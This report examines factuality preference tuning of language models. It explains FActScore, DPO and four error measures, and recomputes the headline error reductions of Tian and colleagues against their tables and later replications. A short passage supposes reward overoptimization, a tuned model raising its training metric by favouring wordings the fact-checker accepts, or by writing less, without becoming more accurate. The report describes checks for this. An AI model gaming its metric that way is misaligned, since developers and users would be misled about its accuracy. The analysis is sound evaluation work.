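# Long-form error reductions from factuality preference tuning: what studies report and how far the gains carry over

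## What is trained and how long-form errors are counted

Factuality preference tuning trains a language model to make fewer false statements. A developer takes a model that already writes fluent text, samples several answers to the same request, ranks them by the share of their factual claims that are correct, and trains the model to produce the higher-ranked answers more often. Most studies of the method concern long-form answers, which run a paragraph or more and make many claims, such as a short biography or a reply to a medical question. A short-form answer is a few words long and makes one claim. Researchers report error reductions ranging from a few percent to more than half. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, and some comes from how the reduction is calculated. The same change in the same answer can count as a 40% reduction or a 29% one, depending on which quantity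 is used in the calculation.

### Why one mark per answer is not enough

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) traces some falsehoods to this stage. If asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, a model that almost always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would be right, but it would do badly in pretraining whenever the data used any other wording. A model that spread its probability over many wordings and many cities, including wrong ones, would do much better, but text sampled from it would sometimes name the wrong city. The same error can occur with every date, job and prize in a biography the model writes, so most of these biographies are partly true.

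Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers to check biographies written by three commercial systems of the time against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them on average. Its sentences averaged 4.4 claims, and 40% of them combined supported and unsupported claims. Precision, the share of claims that were supported, fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. It also fell towards the end of an answer. Min and colleagues thought this was likely because the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, are repeated most in pretraining text, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

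A single verdict on a whole answer doesn't show how much of it is true. If an answer passes only when everything in it is true, an answer that is two-thirds right scores zero, as does one that is a tenth right. Adding a middle label of "partly supported" doesn't fix this, because annotators can disagree about what "partly" means. Min and colleagues therefore used the claim as the unit of scoring and defined it as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information.

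### FActScore, step by step

FActScore is their automatic version of the freelancers' work, and most studies of factuality preference tuning use it or a variant.

A language model splits the answer into claims, and a search component retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim. A second language model, the evaluator, receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and its reply determines whether the claim counts as supported. One variant adds an independent statistical check and accepts a claim only if it passes both tests. An answer's score is the fraction of its claims that are supported. The score of the model being tested is the mean of its answer scores, excluding requests it declined to answer.

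According to Min and colleagues, this way of counting errors assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions fairly well, but a true claim that Wikipedia omits can still count as an error, and a wrong birth year counts as much as a wrong reason for being famous.

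The best variant for each commercial system came within 2 percentage points of the human score. Those scores are averages over all the biographies, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel, and Min and colleagues concede that the procedure is less reliable on individual judgments. Training on FActScore compares single answers with one another, so it depends on scores where the procedure is weaker. Scores also vary with the choice of evaluator, and GPT-4's biographies score 73 with one recommended evaluator and 60 with the other.

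Because the score is a share, a model can raise it by writing less. The released software partly guards against this with a length penalty. According to ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* (2023), a copy of the software's documentation, the penalty lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 claims, or roughly two sentences. The user can change that threshold or set it to zero, and the program also returns the score without the penalty. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) switched the penalty off in *FLAME* because, they argue, their separate test of how well a model follows instructions already covers answers with too little detail. The "FActScore" reported in two papers can therefore be calculated slightly differently for short answers. Neither setting penalizes an answer for shrinking from 40 claims to 20.

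### From prompts to ranked pairs

The pipeline of Tian and colleagues needs no human labels. They had GPT-3.5 write requests about 463 well-known people and 295 medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages, and set aside 288 of the people and 150 of the conditions for training. They sampled answers to the training prompts from Meta's pretrained Llama-1-7b model, taking ten per biography and six for each of six questions about a condition. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the answers to one prompt differ and some contain more errors than others.

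Each answer then gets a truthfulness score. FactTune-FS computes it with FActScore, which requires a reference text. FactTune-MC uses the model's own confidence instead. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question ("What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"), and Llama-1-7b answers it 20 times. A simple word match groups the answers that agree, and the share of answers in the largest group becomes the claim's score. For a question about a year, if 14 of the 20 answers are 1955 and 6 are 1953, the claim scores 0.7. The answer's score is the average over its claims. FactTune-MC relies on calibration, the finding that claims a model gives with 70% confidence tend to be right about 70% of the time. Both variants score answers only during training, and the finished model writes its answers in the ordinary way.

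Tian and colleagues then take every pair of answers to the same prompt, mark the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and drop ties. The ten answers to each biography prompt make 45 pairs and the six to each medical question make 15, so the biographies yield at most 12,960 pairs and the medical questions at most 13,500 (calculated).

Each preference pair records which answer had the higher share of correct claims, but not the margin or which claims were wrong. The label doesn't reward an answer for making more correct claims, so an answer with 9 correct claims out of 10 beats one with 20 out of 25, although the second has more than twice as many correct claims.

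Lin and colleagues tested whether the preferred answers have to come from the model itself. They had a copy of Llama-2 7B with access to a search tool write the preferred answers, and used the plain model's answers as the rejected ones. On biographies, FActScore fell from 35.7 before preference training to 23.5 after it, even though the search-assisted answers were more accurate than the plain model's. They attribute the drop to training that pushed the model to write as if it had information it lacked.

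### The DPO loss

The pairs go into direct preference optimization, or DPO, a training loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. It depends on how far training has shifted the log-probability of each answer, a quantity $g$ for short:

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

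The loss for one pair of answers is then

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

and the DPO loss is the average of $\ell$ over all the pairs.

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from the start of training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer picks.

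Since $g$ is a difference of logarithms, $e^{g(y)}$ is the factor by which the probability of answer $y$ has changed since training began. At the first step the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and each pair contributes $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that pairs the model still ranks wrongly affect training most, and that their effect shrinks once the ranking is right. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

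The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model may drift from the reference model. Suppose the preferred answer has become 148 times likelier and the rejected one has not moved, so that $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ is 5. Over an answer of 150 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, this amounts to an increase of about 3% per token. With $\beta = 0.1$ the pair still contributes 0.47 to the loss, so training can reduce the loss further by widening the gap. With $\beta = 0.5$ it contributes only 0.08, which leaves little to gain. The loss has no separate penalty for drifting; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the constraint as entering only through the reference model.

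In theory, the best solution to this problem multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's quality:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply. An answer that the reference model would practically never write stays practically unwritten. On this idealised picture, preference tuning redistributes probability among things the model could already say, which is some reason to expect it to suppress shaky claims more readily than it supplies new facts.

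The reference model should match whatever produced the pairs, so Rafailov and colleagues start from the SFT model, which has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues use all the sampled answers as examples, both good and bad, so their SFT model learns the format of a short biography without being trained towards accuracy.

### Four measures of error

Let an answer contain $C$ correct and $W$ wrong claims. Then:

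$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{C}{C+W} \qquad \text{error rate} = 1 - \text{precision} = \frac{W}{C+W} \qquad \text{error count} = W$$

$$\text{relative reduction} = \frac{\text{value before} - \text{value after}}{\text{value before}}$$

The last formula works with either the error rate or the error count, and reports differ in which they use. For example, a hypothetical answer might have 20 correct and 5 wrong claims before tuning, and 18 correct and 3 wrong after.

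| | Before | After | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct claims | 20 | 18 | 10% |
| Error count | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| All claims | 25 | 21 | 16% |
| Error rate | 20% | 14.3% | 28.6% |

Both 40% and 29% are correct descriptions. A reader who wants to know how many falsehoods sit on the page should look at the count, and one who wants to know how far to trust any given sentence should look at the rate. The two are linked by the length of the answer. Writing $R$ for relative reduction,

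$$1 - R_{\text{rate}} = (1 - R_{\text{count}}) \times \frac{\text{claims before}}{\text{claims after}}$$

If the answer had shrunk to 12 correct and 3 wrong claims, the error count would still have fallen 40%, but the error rate would not have changed. If it had grown to 32 correct and 5 wrong, the count would have stayed the same while the rate fell 32%. Tian and colleagues use both measures, reporting cuts of 53% and 50% in error rate in their abstract but referring to error count in the introduction. The earlier version of the work, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), also includes a stricter test, "strict improvement", which requires both more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. The invented answer fails this test because it lost two correct claims.

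### Averaging answers or pooling claims

Precision across several answers can be calculated in two ways. If a model writes one answer with 30 claims, 15 of them correct, and another with 10 claims, 9 of them correct, averaging the two precisions gives (50% + 90%)/2 = 70%, while pooling all the claims gives 24 out of 40, or 60%. Min and colleagues define FActScore as the average over answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, appears to define it as the pooled figure, supported claims divided by all claims.

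The gap depends on whether long answers are worse than short ones:

$$\text{pooled precision} = \text{average precision} + \frac{\text{cov}(\text{number of claims},\ \text{precision})}{\text{average number of claims}}$$

where cov is the covariance across answers, negative when longer answers are less accurate. In published tables the gap can be large. Lin and colleagues report a precision of 54.4% for their SFT model on FAVA, a set of information-seeking requests on varied topics, alongside averages of 21.2 correct and 25.8 wrong claims, which pool to 45.1% (arithmetic). For the medical answers of Llama-2-Chat, Tian and colleagues report 61.9% where their counts pool to 59.0% (arithmetic); on biographies the two figures nearly coincide. Since the papers print average counts and not the counts for each answer, a reader can recompute only the pooled version, and should not expect it to match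 the printed percentage.

### Starting model and comparison model

A relative reduction also depends on which model's errors it is measured against. A pretrained model has seen only raw text, so researchers put a few example answers in the prompt to get usable output. An SFT model has also been trained on example answers. A chat model, such as Meta's Llama-2-Chat, has been trained by its developer to be a helpful assistant, usually with human preferences as well as examples. The comparison model, whose errors form the denominator, can differ from the starting model, whose weights DPO begins to change. In the main experiment of Tian and colleagues, the starting model is an SFT model, but the headline reductions are relative to Llama-2-Chat. In a second experiment, they start from the chat model itself.

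The biography scores that Lin and colleagues report for Llama-2 70B show how much this matters. After they tuned their SFT model on factuality pairs, its precision was 47.1%, which is an error rate of 52.9%. The reductions below are calculated from their scores.

| Comparison model | Its precision | Its error rate | Change in error rate after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-Chat | 33.2% | 66.8% | 21% lower |
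| SFT model (the starting model) | 44.7% | 55.3% | 4% lower |
| Pretrained model with five examples | 53.1% | 46.9% | 13% higher |

All three rows use the same tuned model, but only the middle row isolates the effect of preference training. The first row also includes every other difference between the SFT model and Llama-2-Chat, which wrote about 67 claims per biography to the SFT model's 48. Lin and colleagues suspect that ordinary preference training favours long, detailed answers and so brings in more false claims. The third row compares the tuned model with the pretrained model before supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

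SFT baselines also vary with their training data. Lin and colleagues trained this SFT model on answers written by people, which can contain facts the model never learned, and its precision dropped 8 points from the pretrained level. When they instead fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on biographies sampled from the model itself, precision dropped about 1 point. A weak SFT step leaves more errors for the preference step to remove, so a reduction measured from the starting model can still look better or worse depending on how that model was fine-tuned.

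## Recomputing the first reported reductions on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues published three different pairs of headline figures for the same method. In their November 2023 preprint, they reported cutting the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions. At a NeurIPS conference workshop that year, they claimed reductions of "over 50%" and 20–30%. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024, the figures are 53% and 50%. The preprint and ICLR tables are detailed enough to recompute the reductions, and the 53% doesn't match the ICLR table.

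### What the experiment compared

All the models have 7 billion parameters. In the ICLR version, the test set has one request about each of 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were absent from training. Examples are "Write me a paragraph biography of Mary Wollstonecraft" and "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" The validation set covers another 50 people and 45 conditions.

For FActScore, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and a copy of Llama-1-7b fine-tuned for fact-checking checks them. For medical answers, GPT-3.5 also checks whether each claim is relevant to the question, and only claims that are both correct and relevant count towards precision. The medical error rate therefore includes some claims that are true but irrelevant. Tian and colleagues skipped this step for biographies because nearly every claim was relevant.

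They sampled the training answers from Llama-1-7b and mention no separate set for Llama-2. If there was none, the Llama-2 models were tuned on pairs of answers from a different model. That would depart from the general recipe in Section 3 of their paper, which samples from the model to be tuned.

The study compared the tuned models with three baselines. Inference-time intervention (ITI) finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates correct claims from incorrect ones, and shifts the activations toward the correct side while the model writes. ITI was trained on FActScore labels, so it too learned from the metric later used to grade it. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) compares the next-word predictions at the model's last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability rose between the two. ITI and DoLa both work on the SFT model without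 changing its weights. The third baseline is Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Tian and colleagues tried a second confidence-based variant, FactTune-EC. FactTune-MC scores a claim by the largest group's share of the resampled answers, while FactTune-EC uses the expected confidence, which is the sum of the squared shares. The birth year with 14 answers of 1955 and 6 of 1953 scores 0.7 under FactTune-MC and 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 under FactTune-EC.

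The ICLR version gives these precisions, in percent:

| Method | Llama-1, biographies | Llama-1, medical | Llama-2, biographies | Llama-2, medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 69.6 | 60.0 | 68.7 | 62.7 |
| ITI | 73.0 | 53.8 | 71.2 | 69.0 |
| DoLa | 73.7 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat | n/a | n/a | 77.4 | 61.9 |
| FactTune-FS | 81.2 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 80.9 |
| FactTune-MC | 81.9 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 70.6 |
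| FactTune-EC | 79.0 | 64.1 | 79.7 | 71.0 |

FactTune-FS has the highest precision in three of the four columns. The exception is Llama-1 biographies, where FactTune-MC is slightly more precise even though it uses no external references. On medical questions, the confidence-based variants score 8 to 11 points lower than FactTune-FS.

The gains depend heavily on how the claims are extracted. Tian and colleagues tried a simpler version for Llama-1 that skips GPT-3.5, picks out the named entities in an answer and resamples those. With the largest-group score, it cut the SFT model's error rate by 15% on biographies and 1% on medical questions, compared with 40% and 17% for the full procedure (percentages calculated for this report). A more capable component didn't always help. In the preprint, using GPT-3.5 instead of plain word matching to decide which resampled answers agree gave worse biography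 results.

### The headline figures against the tables

The three versions compare as follows. Both recomputed columns are arithmetic and use the printed precision of Llama-2-Chat and of FactTune-FS on Llama-2.

| Version | Test people / conditions | Biographies, reported | Biographies, recomputed | Medical, reported | Medical, recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint, November 2023 | 59 / 50 | 58% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
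| Workshop abstract, 2023 | not stated | over 50% | no table | 20–30% | no table |
| ICLR paper, 2024 | 125 / 100 | 53% | 47% | 50% | 50% |

Recomputing the preprint's figures confirms them. In the ICLR version, biography precision is 77.4% for Llama-2-Chat and 88.0% for FactTune-FS, so the error rate falls from 22.6% to 12.0%, a 47% reduction. Because the printed scores are rounded, the exact reduction could be anywhere from 46.6% to 47.2%.

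No other obvious way of calculating the reduction gives 53% either. Pooling the claims gives 45%, counting errors gives 56%, and measuring from the SFT model gives 62% (own calculations). Dividing 12.0 by 22.6 does give 53%, but that is the share of the error rate that *remains* after tuning. Tian and colleagues don't show their working, so the cause of the mismatch is unknown. The medical figure doesn't help explain it, because the error rate there halves, from 38.1% to 19.1%, which makes the share removed and the share remaining both 50%. The abstract on the conference's own page repeats the 53%, so readers are likely to see that figure first.

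Tian and colleagues presented one version at a workshop on instruction tuning. It is easy to confuse with the other two because all three have nearly the same title. Its abstract gives a range of 20–30% for Llama-2 against "existing RLHF procedures or decoding strategies", which covers several comparisons, and has no accompanying table. Calculated from the preprint's medical scores for Llama-2, the reductions are 20% against ITI, 30% against DoLa and 40% against Llama-2-Chat. The abstract's range would fit the two decoding baselines, ITI and DoLa, but the abstract doesn't confirm that it is based on them.

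In the body of the ICLR paper, Tian and colleagues also claim that FactTune-FS improves on the RLHF and decoding baselines "by at least 11% on biographies and 13% on medical question-answering", but they don't say what the percentages measure. The smallest gap on biographies, between FactTune-FS and DoLa on Llama-1, is 7.5 points of precision, or a relative rise of 10%, so 11% is too high to be the minimum on either reading. If the percentages refer to cuts in error rate, the claim understates the result, because the smallest cut relative to any of these baselines is about 29% on both subjects (my calculation).

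### Why the figures moved between versions

The recomputed biography reduction fell from 58% in the preprint to 47% in the ICLR paper, while the medical one rose from 40% to 50%. The method looks about equally good in both domains in the ICLR paper, though it looked much better on biographies in the preprint.

Part of the change in the reductions comes from the baselines. On Llama-1 biographies, FactTune-FS scored 81.2% in both the preprint and the ICLR paper, but the score of the SFT model it started from rose from 56.8% to 69.6% between the two. The SFT model's average number of wrong claims fell from 12.16 to 6.54. The cut in error rate, calculated from these scores, therefore shrank from 56% to 38%.

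The size of the test sets matters too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so that an average score has a standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of independent questions. Claims inside one answer aren't independent of each other, since they concern the same person. The right $n$ for a biography test is therefore closer to the number of biographies than to the number of claims.

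For the preprint, $n$ may have been smaller than 59 or 50. Its main table gives 44 average claim counts to two decimals, and 42 of them equal a whole number divided by 32, after rounding. About a third would match by chance. The preprint doesn't confirm it, but the averages probably cover 32 answers per model, which is also the number of Llama-2 answers in one of its style comparisons.

None of the versions includes standard deviations or error bars, so any estimate of the noise needs an assumption. If precision varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the two models' answers are independent, the 95% range around the ICLR paper's 47% works out to roughly 34% to 60%. The range around the preprint's 58%, with 32 answers, is roughly 36% to 81%. The ranges are wide because a relative reduction divides one small uncertain number by another. On these assumptions,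 the two versions don't contradict each other, and neither supports a more precise claim than a reduction of around half.

Treating the two models' scores as independent is pessimistic, because both models answer the same requests. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. This shrinks the standard error when both models tend to score low on the same questions. In his example, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance. Pairing should help with biographies, since Min and colleagues found that precision is lower for more obscure people. But it requires the score of every answer, and the published tables contain only averages.

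### The comparison model

The table below shows how much the reduction in Llama-2's error rate changes with the comparison model. The reductions are calculated from the ICLR tables.

| Model that was tuned | Compared with | FactTune-FS, biographies | FactTune-FS, medical | FactTune-MC, biographies | FactTune-MC, medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | Llama-2-Chat | 47% | 50% | 4% | 23% |
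| SFT model | SFT model | 62% | 49% | 31% | 21% |
| Llama-2-Chat | Llama-2-Chat | 21% | 13% | 9% | 2% |

On medical questions, the choice between the baselines in the first two rows hardly matters because the SFT model and Llama-2-Chat have nearly the same precision. On biographies, Llama-2-Chat is 9 points more precise than the SFT model, so the same tuned model shows a smaller error reduction against Llama-2-Chat, which is the baseline the abstract uses. FactTune-MC reduces biography errors by only 4% against that baseline. The abstract's headline result is for FactTune-FS alone, although the sentence before it credits both ways of ranking answers.

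The bottom row is the relevant one for a developer who wants an existing chat assistant to make fewer mistakes. When Tian and colleagues tuned Llama-2-Chat on FActScore rankings, its precision rose from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical questions. These are reductions in errors of 21% and 13%, less than half the headline reduction on biographies and about a quarter of it on medical questions. The preprint's figures for the same experiment work out to reductions of 33% and 13%, so only the biography reduction shrank in the larger test. Preferences built from the other subject also helped the chat model, but by less.

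The gains from confidence-based rankings were small. Tian and colleagues write that tuning improved the chat model's accuracy more than DoLa did, which is clearly true for FactTune-FS. But FactTune-MC beat DoLa by only 0.2 points on biographies and 0.3 on medical questions, far too little to distinguish from noise with test sets of this size, and FactTune-EC scored 0.9 points below DoLa on biographies.

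The paper doesn't explain why the chat model gained so much less. One possibility is that the preference pairs suited it less well. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model for the task on answers like those in the pairs, whereas Llama-2-Chat had its own style, and the pairs came from a different model that didn't share it. DPO may therefore have been comparing answers that Llama-2-Chat was unlikely to write. The paper doesn't test this.

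In the top row, the tuned SFT model is more accurate than the tuned chat model, at 88.0% against 82.1% on biographies and 80.9% against 66.7% on medical questions. These figures don't rank the two models as products, because the tuned SFT model specializes in short biographies or short medical answers, while Llama-2-Chat has to handle whatever a user asks.

### Adding DoLa to a tuned model

DoLa acts while a model generates text, so it can be used with a model that has already been tuned for factuality. Tian and colleagues tried this with the FactTune-FS models. The values in the last two columns are calculated, and a minus sign means fewer errors.

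| Model and subject | Precision, FactTune-FS | Precision with DoLa added | Change in error rate, ICLR | Change in error rate, preprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1, biographies | 81.2% | 83.1% | −10% | −28% |
| Llama-1, medical | 74.6% | 78.5% | −15% | −20% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 88.0% | 87.3% | +6% | +29% |
| Llama-2, medical | 80.9% | 83.0% | −11% | −5% |

In both versions, three combinations improve and Llama-2 biographies get worse. Tian and colleagues conclude that the two approaches may work through complementary mechanisms, but note that their test isn't comprehensive. The changes in the ICLR paper are all under 4 points. With the 15-point spread assumed above, the difference between two independent averages of 100 answers has a 95% margin of about 4 points (calculated here), so no single row is strong evidence. The agreement between versions is better evidence,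 though they may share models or data.

There is also reason to doubt the Llama-2 results in particular, because DoLa alone made almost no difference to the Llama-2 SFT model. The scores were 68.4% against 68.7% on biographies, and 62.7% on medical questions with and without DoLa. If DoLa does nothing for the SFT model, a 2-point gain on the factuality-tuned model could easily be chance.

### Checking the metric with people and with GPT-4

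FactTune-FS trains on FActScore rankings and is then evaluated with FActScore, so a model could learn to score higher without becoming more accurate, for instance by favouring wordings that the fact-checking model tends to accept. This failure is called reward overoptimization. FactTune-MC offers some indirect reassurance, since it used no FActScore labels in training and still raised the FActScore precision of both SFT models on both subjects. Tian and colleagues also ran two direct checks.

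The first check used raters hired through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, at about $16–18 an hour. Each rater received a prompt, an answer and the title of the Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted the facts in the answer and how many of them were wrong. The raters judged 25 answers from each of two models, the Llama-1 SFT model and FactTune-FS. The table compares their judgments with FActScore's on the same subset and on the whole ICLR test set. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

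| Subject and judge | SFT model | FactTune-FS | Gain in points | Cut in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, human raters | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 | 63% |
| Biographies, FActScore, same subset | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 | 76% |
| Biographies, FActScore, whole test set | 69.6% | 81.2% | 11.6 | 38% |
| Medical, human raters | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 | 52% |
| Medical, FActScore, same subset | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 | 58% |
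| Medical, FActScore, whole test set | 60.0% | 74.6% | 14.6 | 37% |

The tuned model was much more accurate according to both the raters and FActScore. FActScore's accuracy scores were 7 to 9 points higher than the raters' on biographies and 3 to 13 points lower on medical answers. On both subjects, the relative reduction in errors was smaller in the raters' judgment.

The third and sixth rows show that the gain on these 25 answers, as measured by FActScore, was about twice the gain on the whole ICLR test set. The same eight numbers for the subset already appear in the preprint, so the human check predates the ICLR results and its answers may come from earlier versions of the models. Whatever the reason for the larger gain, the human figures of 63% and 52% confirm that people see an improvement, but they shouldn't be applied to the full test because the improvement on this sample was unusually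 large.

The Llama-1 answers average about 18 to 20 claims on biographies, so 25 answers gave the raters roughly 450 to 500 claims from each model. If each claim were an independent trial, the 95% range would be 21 to 32 points for the 26-point gain on biographies and 12 to 23 points for the medical gain. If all the claims in an answer were right or wrong together, each answer would count only once, and the ranges would be 2 to 50 points on biographies and −6 to 41 on medical questions (calculated here). The correct ranges lie between these two sets, because most answers mix right and wrong claims. Miller found that allowing for related groups of questions in three popular tests made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times larger. With the 15-point spread used earlier, the ranges are 18 to 35 points on biographies and 9 to 26 on medical questions.

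Even those ranges are probably a little too narrow. They rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements approximately follow a bell curve, and 25 is not many. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often the usual error bars contained it. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The usual correction for grouped questions didn't fix the problem in small samples. The human check is therefore good evidence that tuning made the answers more accurate, but weak evidence about whether it removed a third of the errors or two thirds.

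The human raters used the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, so both could count a true claim missing from Wikipedia as an error. Tian and colleagues don't report how many people rated each answer or how often the raters agreed. They cite Min and colleagues for a cost of about $2,000 to annotate 505 biographies. At that rate, they could have checked all 125 test biographies from two models for about $1,000.

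For the second check, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the factual errors in answers from the SFT, FactTune-FS and FactTune-MC models on both subjects. They plotted the average count for each model and subject against FActScore's average and found the two highly correlated, with FactTune-FS well below the SFT model on both subjects. This rules out the simplest kind of overoptimization, in which only the training metric improves. But the plot has only six points, and the correlation shows only that the two methods rank the models similarly. Because GPT-4's counts are scaled by the largest count for each subject, the plot would look the same if GPT-4 found half or twice as many errors as FActScore.

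### Fluency

For each method, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs of answers, one from the method and one from the SFT model, and pick the more fluent answer in each pair. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals calculated for this report, using a formula for proportions that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples.

| Method | Judged more fluent than the SFT model | Range |
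| --- | --- | --- |
| FactTune-EC | 80% | 71–87% |
| FactTune-MC | 75% | 66–82% |
| ITI | 57% | 47–66% |
| FactTune-FS | 33% | 25–43% |
| DoLa | 16% | 10–24% |

FactTune-FS, the variant with the headline reductions, lost this comparison about two times in three. Tian and colleagues correctly emphasize that FactTune-MC and FactTune-EC improve both factuality and fluency, but those variants made smaller gains against Llama-2-Chat. No variant in the study both halves the error rate and produces more fluent text.

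According to the preprint, tuned answers had simpler, more direct sentences and less of a storytelling style, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 answers and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 answers. Whether that is a loss depends on the use, since a reader looking up a drug's side effects may well prefer the plainer answer.

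One of the printed samples shows both the plainer style and the errors that remain after tuning. The SFT model's biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig credits her with directing *Lady Bird* and lists a Tony nomination for the film, although Tonys are theatre awards. The FactTune-FS version omits the Tony nomination and adds her birth year. It also names *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice in five sentences, and lists an Oscar nomination for Best Actress for her performance in *Lady Bird*, which she didn't act in.

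## Comparing other groups' repetitions on biographies and medical questions

Other groups have repeated the biography experiment, and tuning usually raised precision there too. Their error reductions range from almost nothing to 41%, and most are well below the headline figures of Tian and colleagues. There is no comparable repetition for medical questions, and the closest study uses a score that can't be converted into an error rate.

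All of these studies re-implemented the method, with each group sampling its own answers, building its own preference pairs and choosing its own test requests. None reports a score on the ICLR test set of 125 people and 100 medical conditions. They therefore show whether the method works elsewhere, but not whether the original set-up would produce the 47% and 50% figures again.

### Four biography studies and one medical study

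The closest repetition of FactTune-FS is a pilot study by Lin and colleagues on Llama-2 7B. They used 500 people from the benchmark of Min and colleagues, spread evenly across nationalities, professions and levels of fame. Biographies of five of them served as examples in the prompt. The pretrained model then wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495, and Lin and colleagues trained the SFT model on all of these. They built the DPO pairs as FactTune-FS does, which gives at most 22,275 pairs (45 for each of the 495 people). They tested on 183 other people from the same benchmark.

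Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, ran FactTune-FS on Llama-2-7B-Chat as a baseline for their own method and tested it on biographies of the same 183 people. The study isn't fully independent, because Huaxiu Yao is also an author of the original work.

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had the models write biographies of people from a YouGov ranking of popular people and ordered the biographies by FActScore, which gave 2,730 preference pairs for Llama-2 and 2,777 for Llama-3. Their biography test covers 44 people.

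Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, repeated the confidence-based variant, FactTune-MC, on the pretrained Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B models. They also tested Self-Eval-SKT, a new measure of the model's confidence. They trained on biographies of 50 people and tested on biographies of 100, again drawn from the benchmark of Min and colleagues.

The medical study is by Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, who trained 7-billion-parameter models in repeated rounds on answers to patients' questions.

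The table collects the main results. The last column is arithmetic from the unrounded scores.

| Study | Model and ranking | Compared with | Test set | Evaluator | Precision before | Precision after | Cut in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, FActScore | SFT model | 183 people, mixed fame | FActScore (Llama plus statistical check) | 37.9% | 41.6% | 6% |
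| Kang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, FActScore | Untuned chat model | 183 people, mixed fame | FActScore (ChatGPT) | 36.8% | 45.4% | 14% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, FActScore | Untuned chat model | 44 popular people | FActScore | 82.1% | 87.4% | 29% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FActScore | Untuned chat model | 44 popular people | FActScore | 86.4% | 91.9% | 41% |
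| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-7B, FactTune-MC | Pretrained model with five examples | 100 people, mixed fame | FActScore | 30.7% | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, FactTune-MC | Pretrained model with five examples | 100 people, mixed fame | FActScore | 40.5% | 42.7% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-7B, Self-Eval-SKT | Pretrained model with five examples | 100 people, mixed fame | FActScore | 30.7% | 38.3% | 11% |
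| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Self-Eval-SKT | Pretrained model with five examples | 100 people, mixed fame | FActScore | 40.5% | 46.5% | 10% |
| Jeong and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, mixed medical score | Untuned model | 201 patient questions | BioBERT classifier | 0.8 (not a precision) | 38.2 (not a precision) | n/a |

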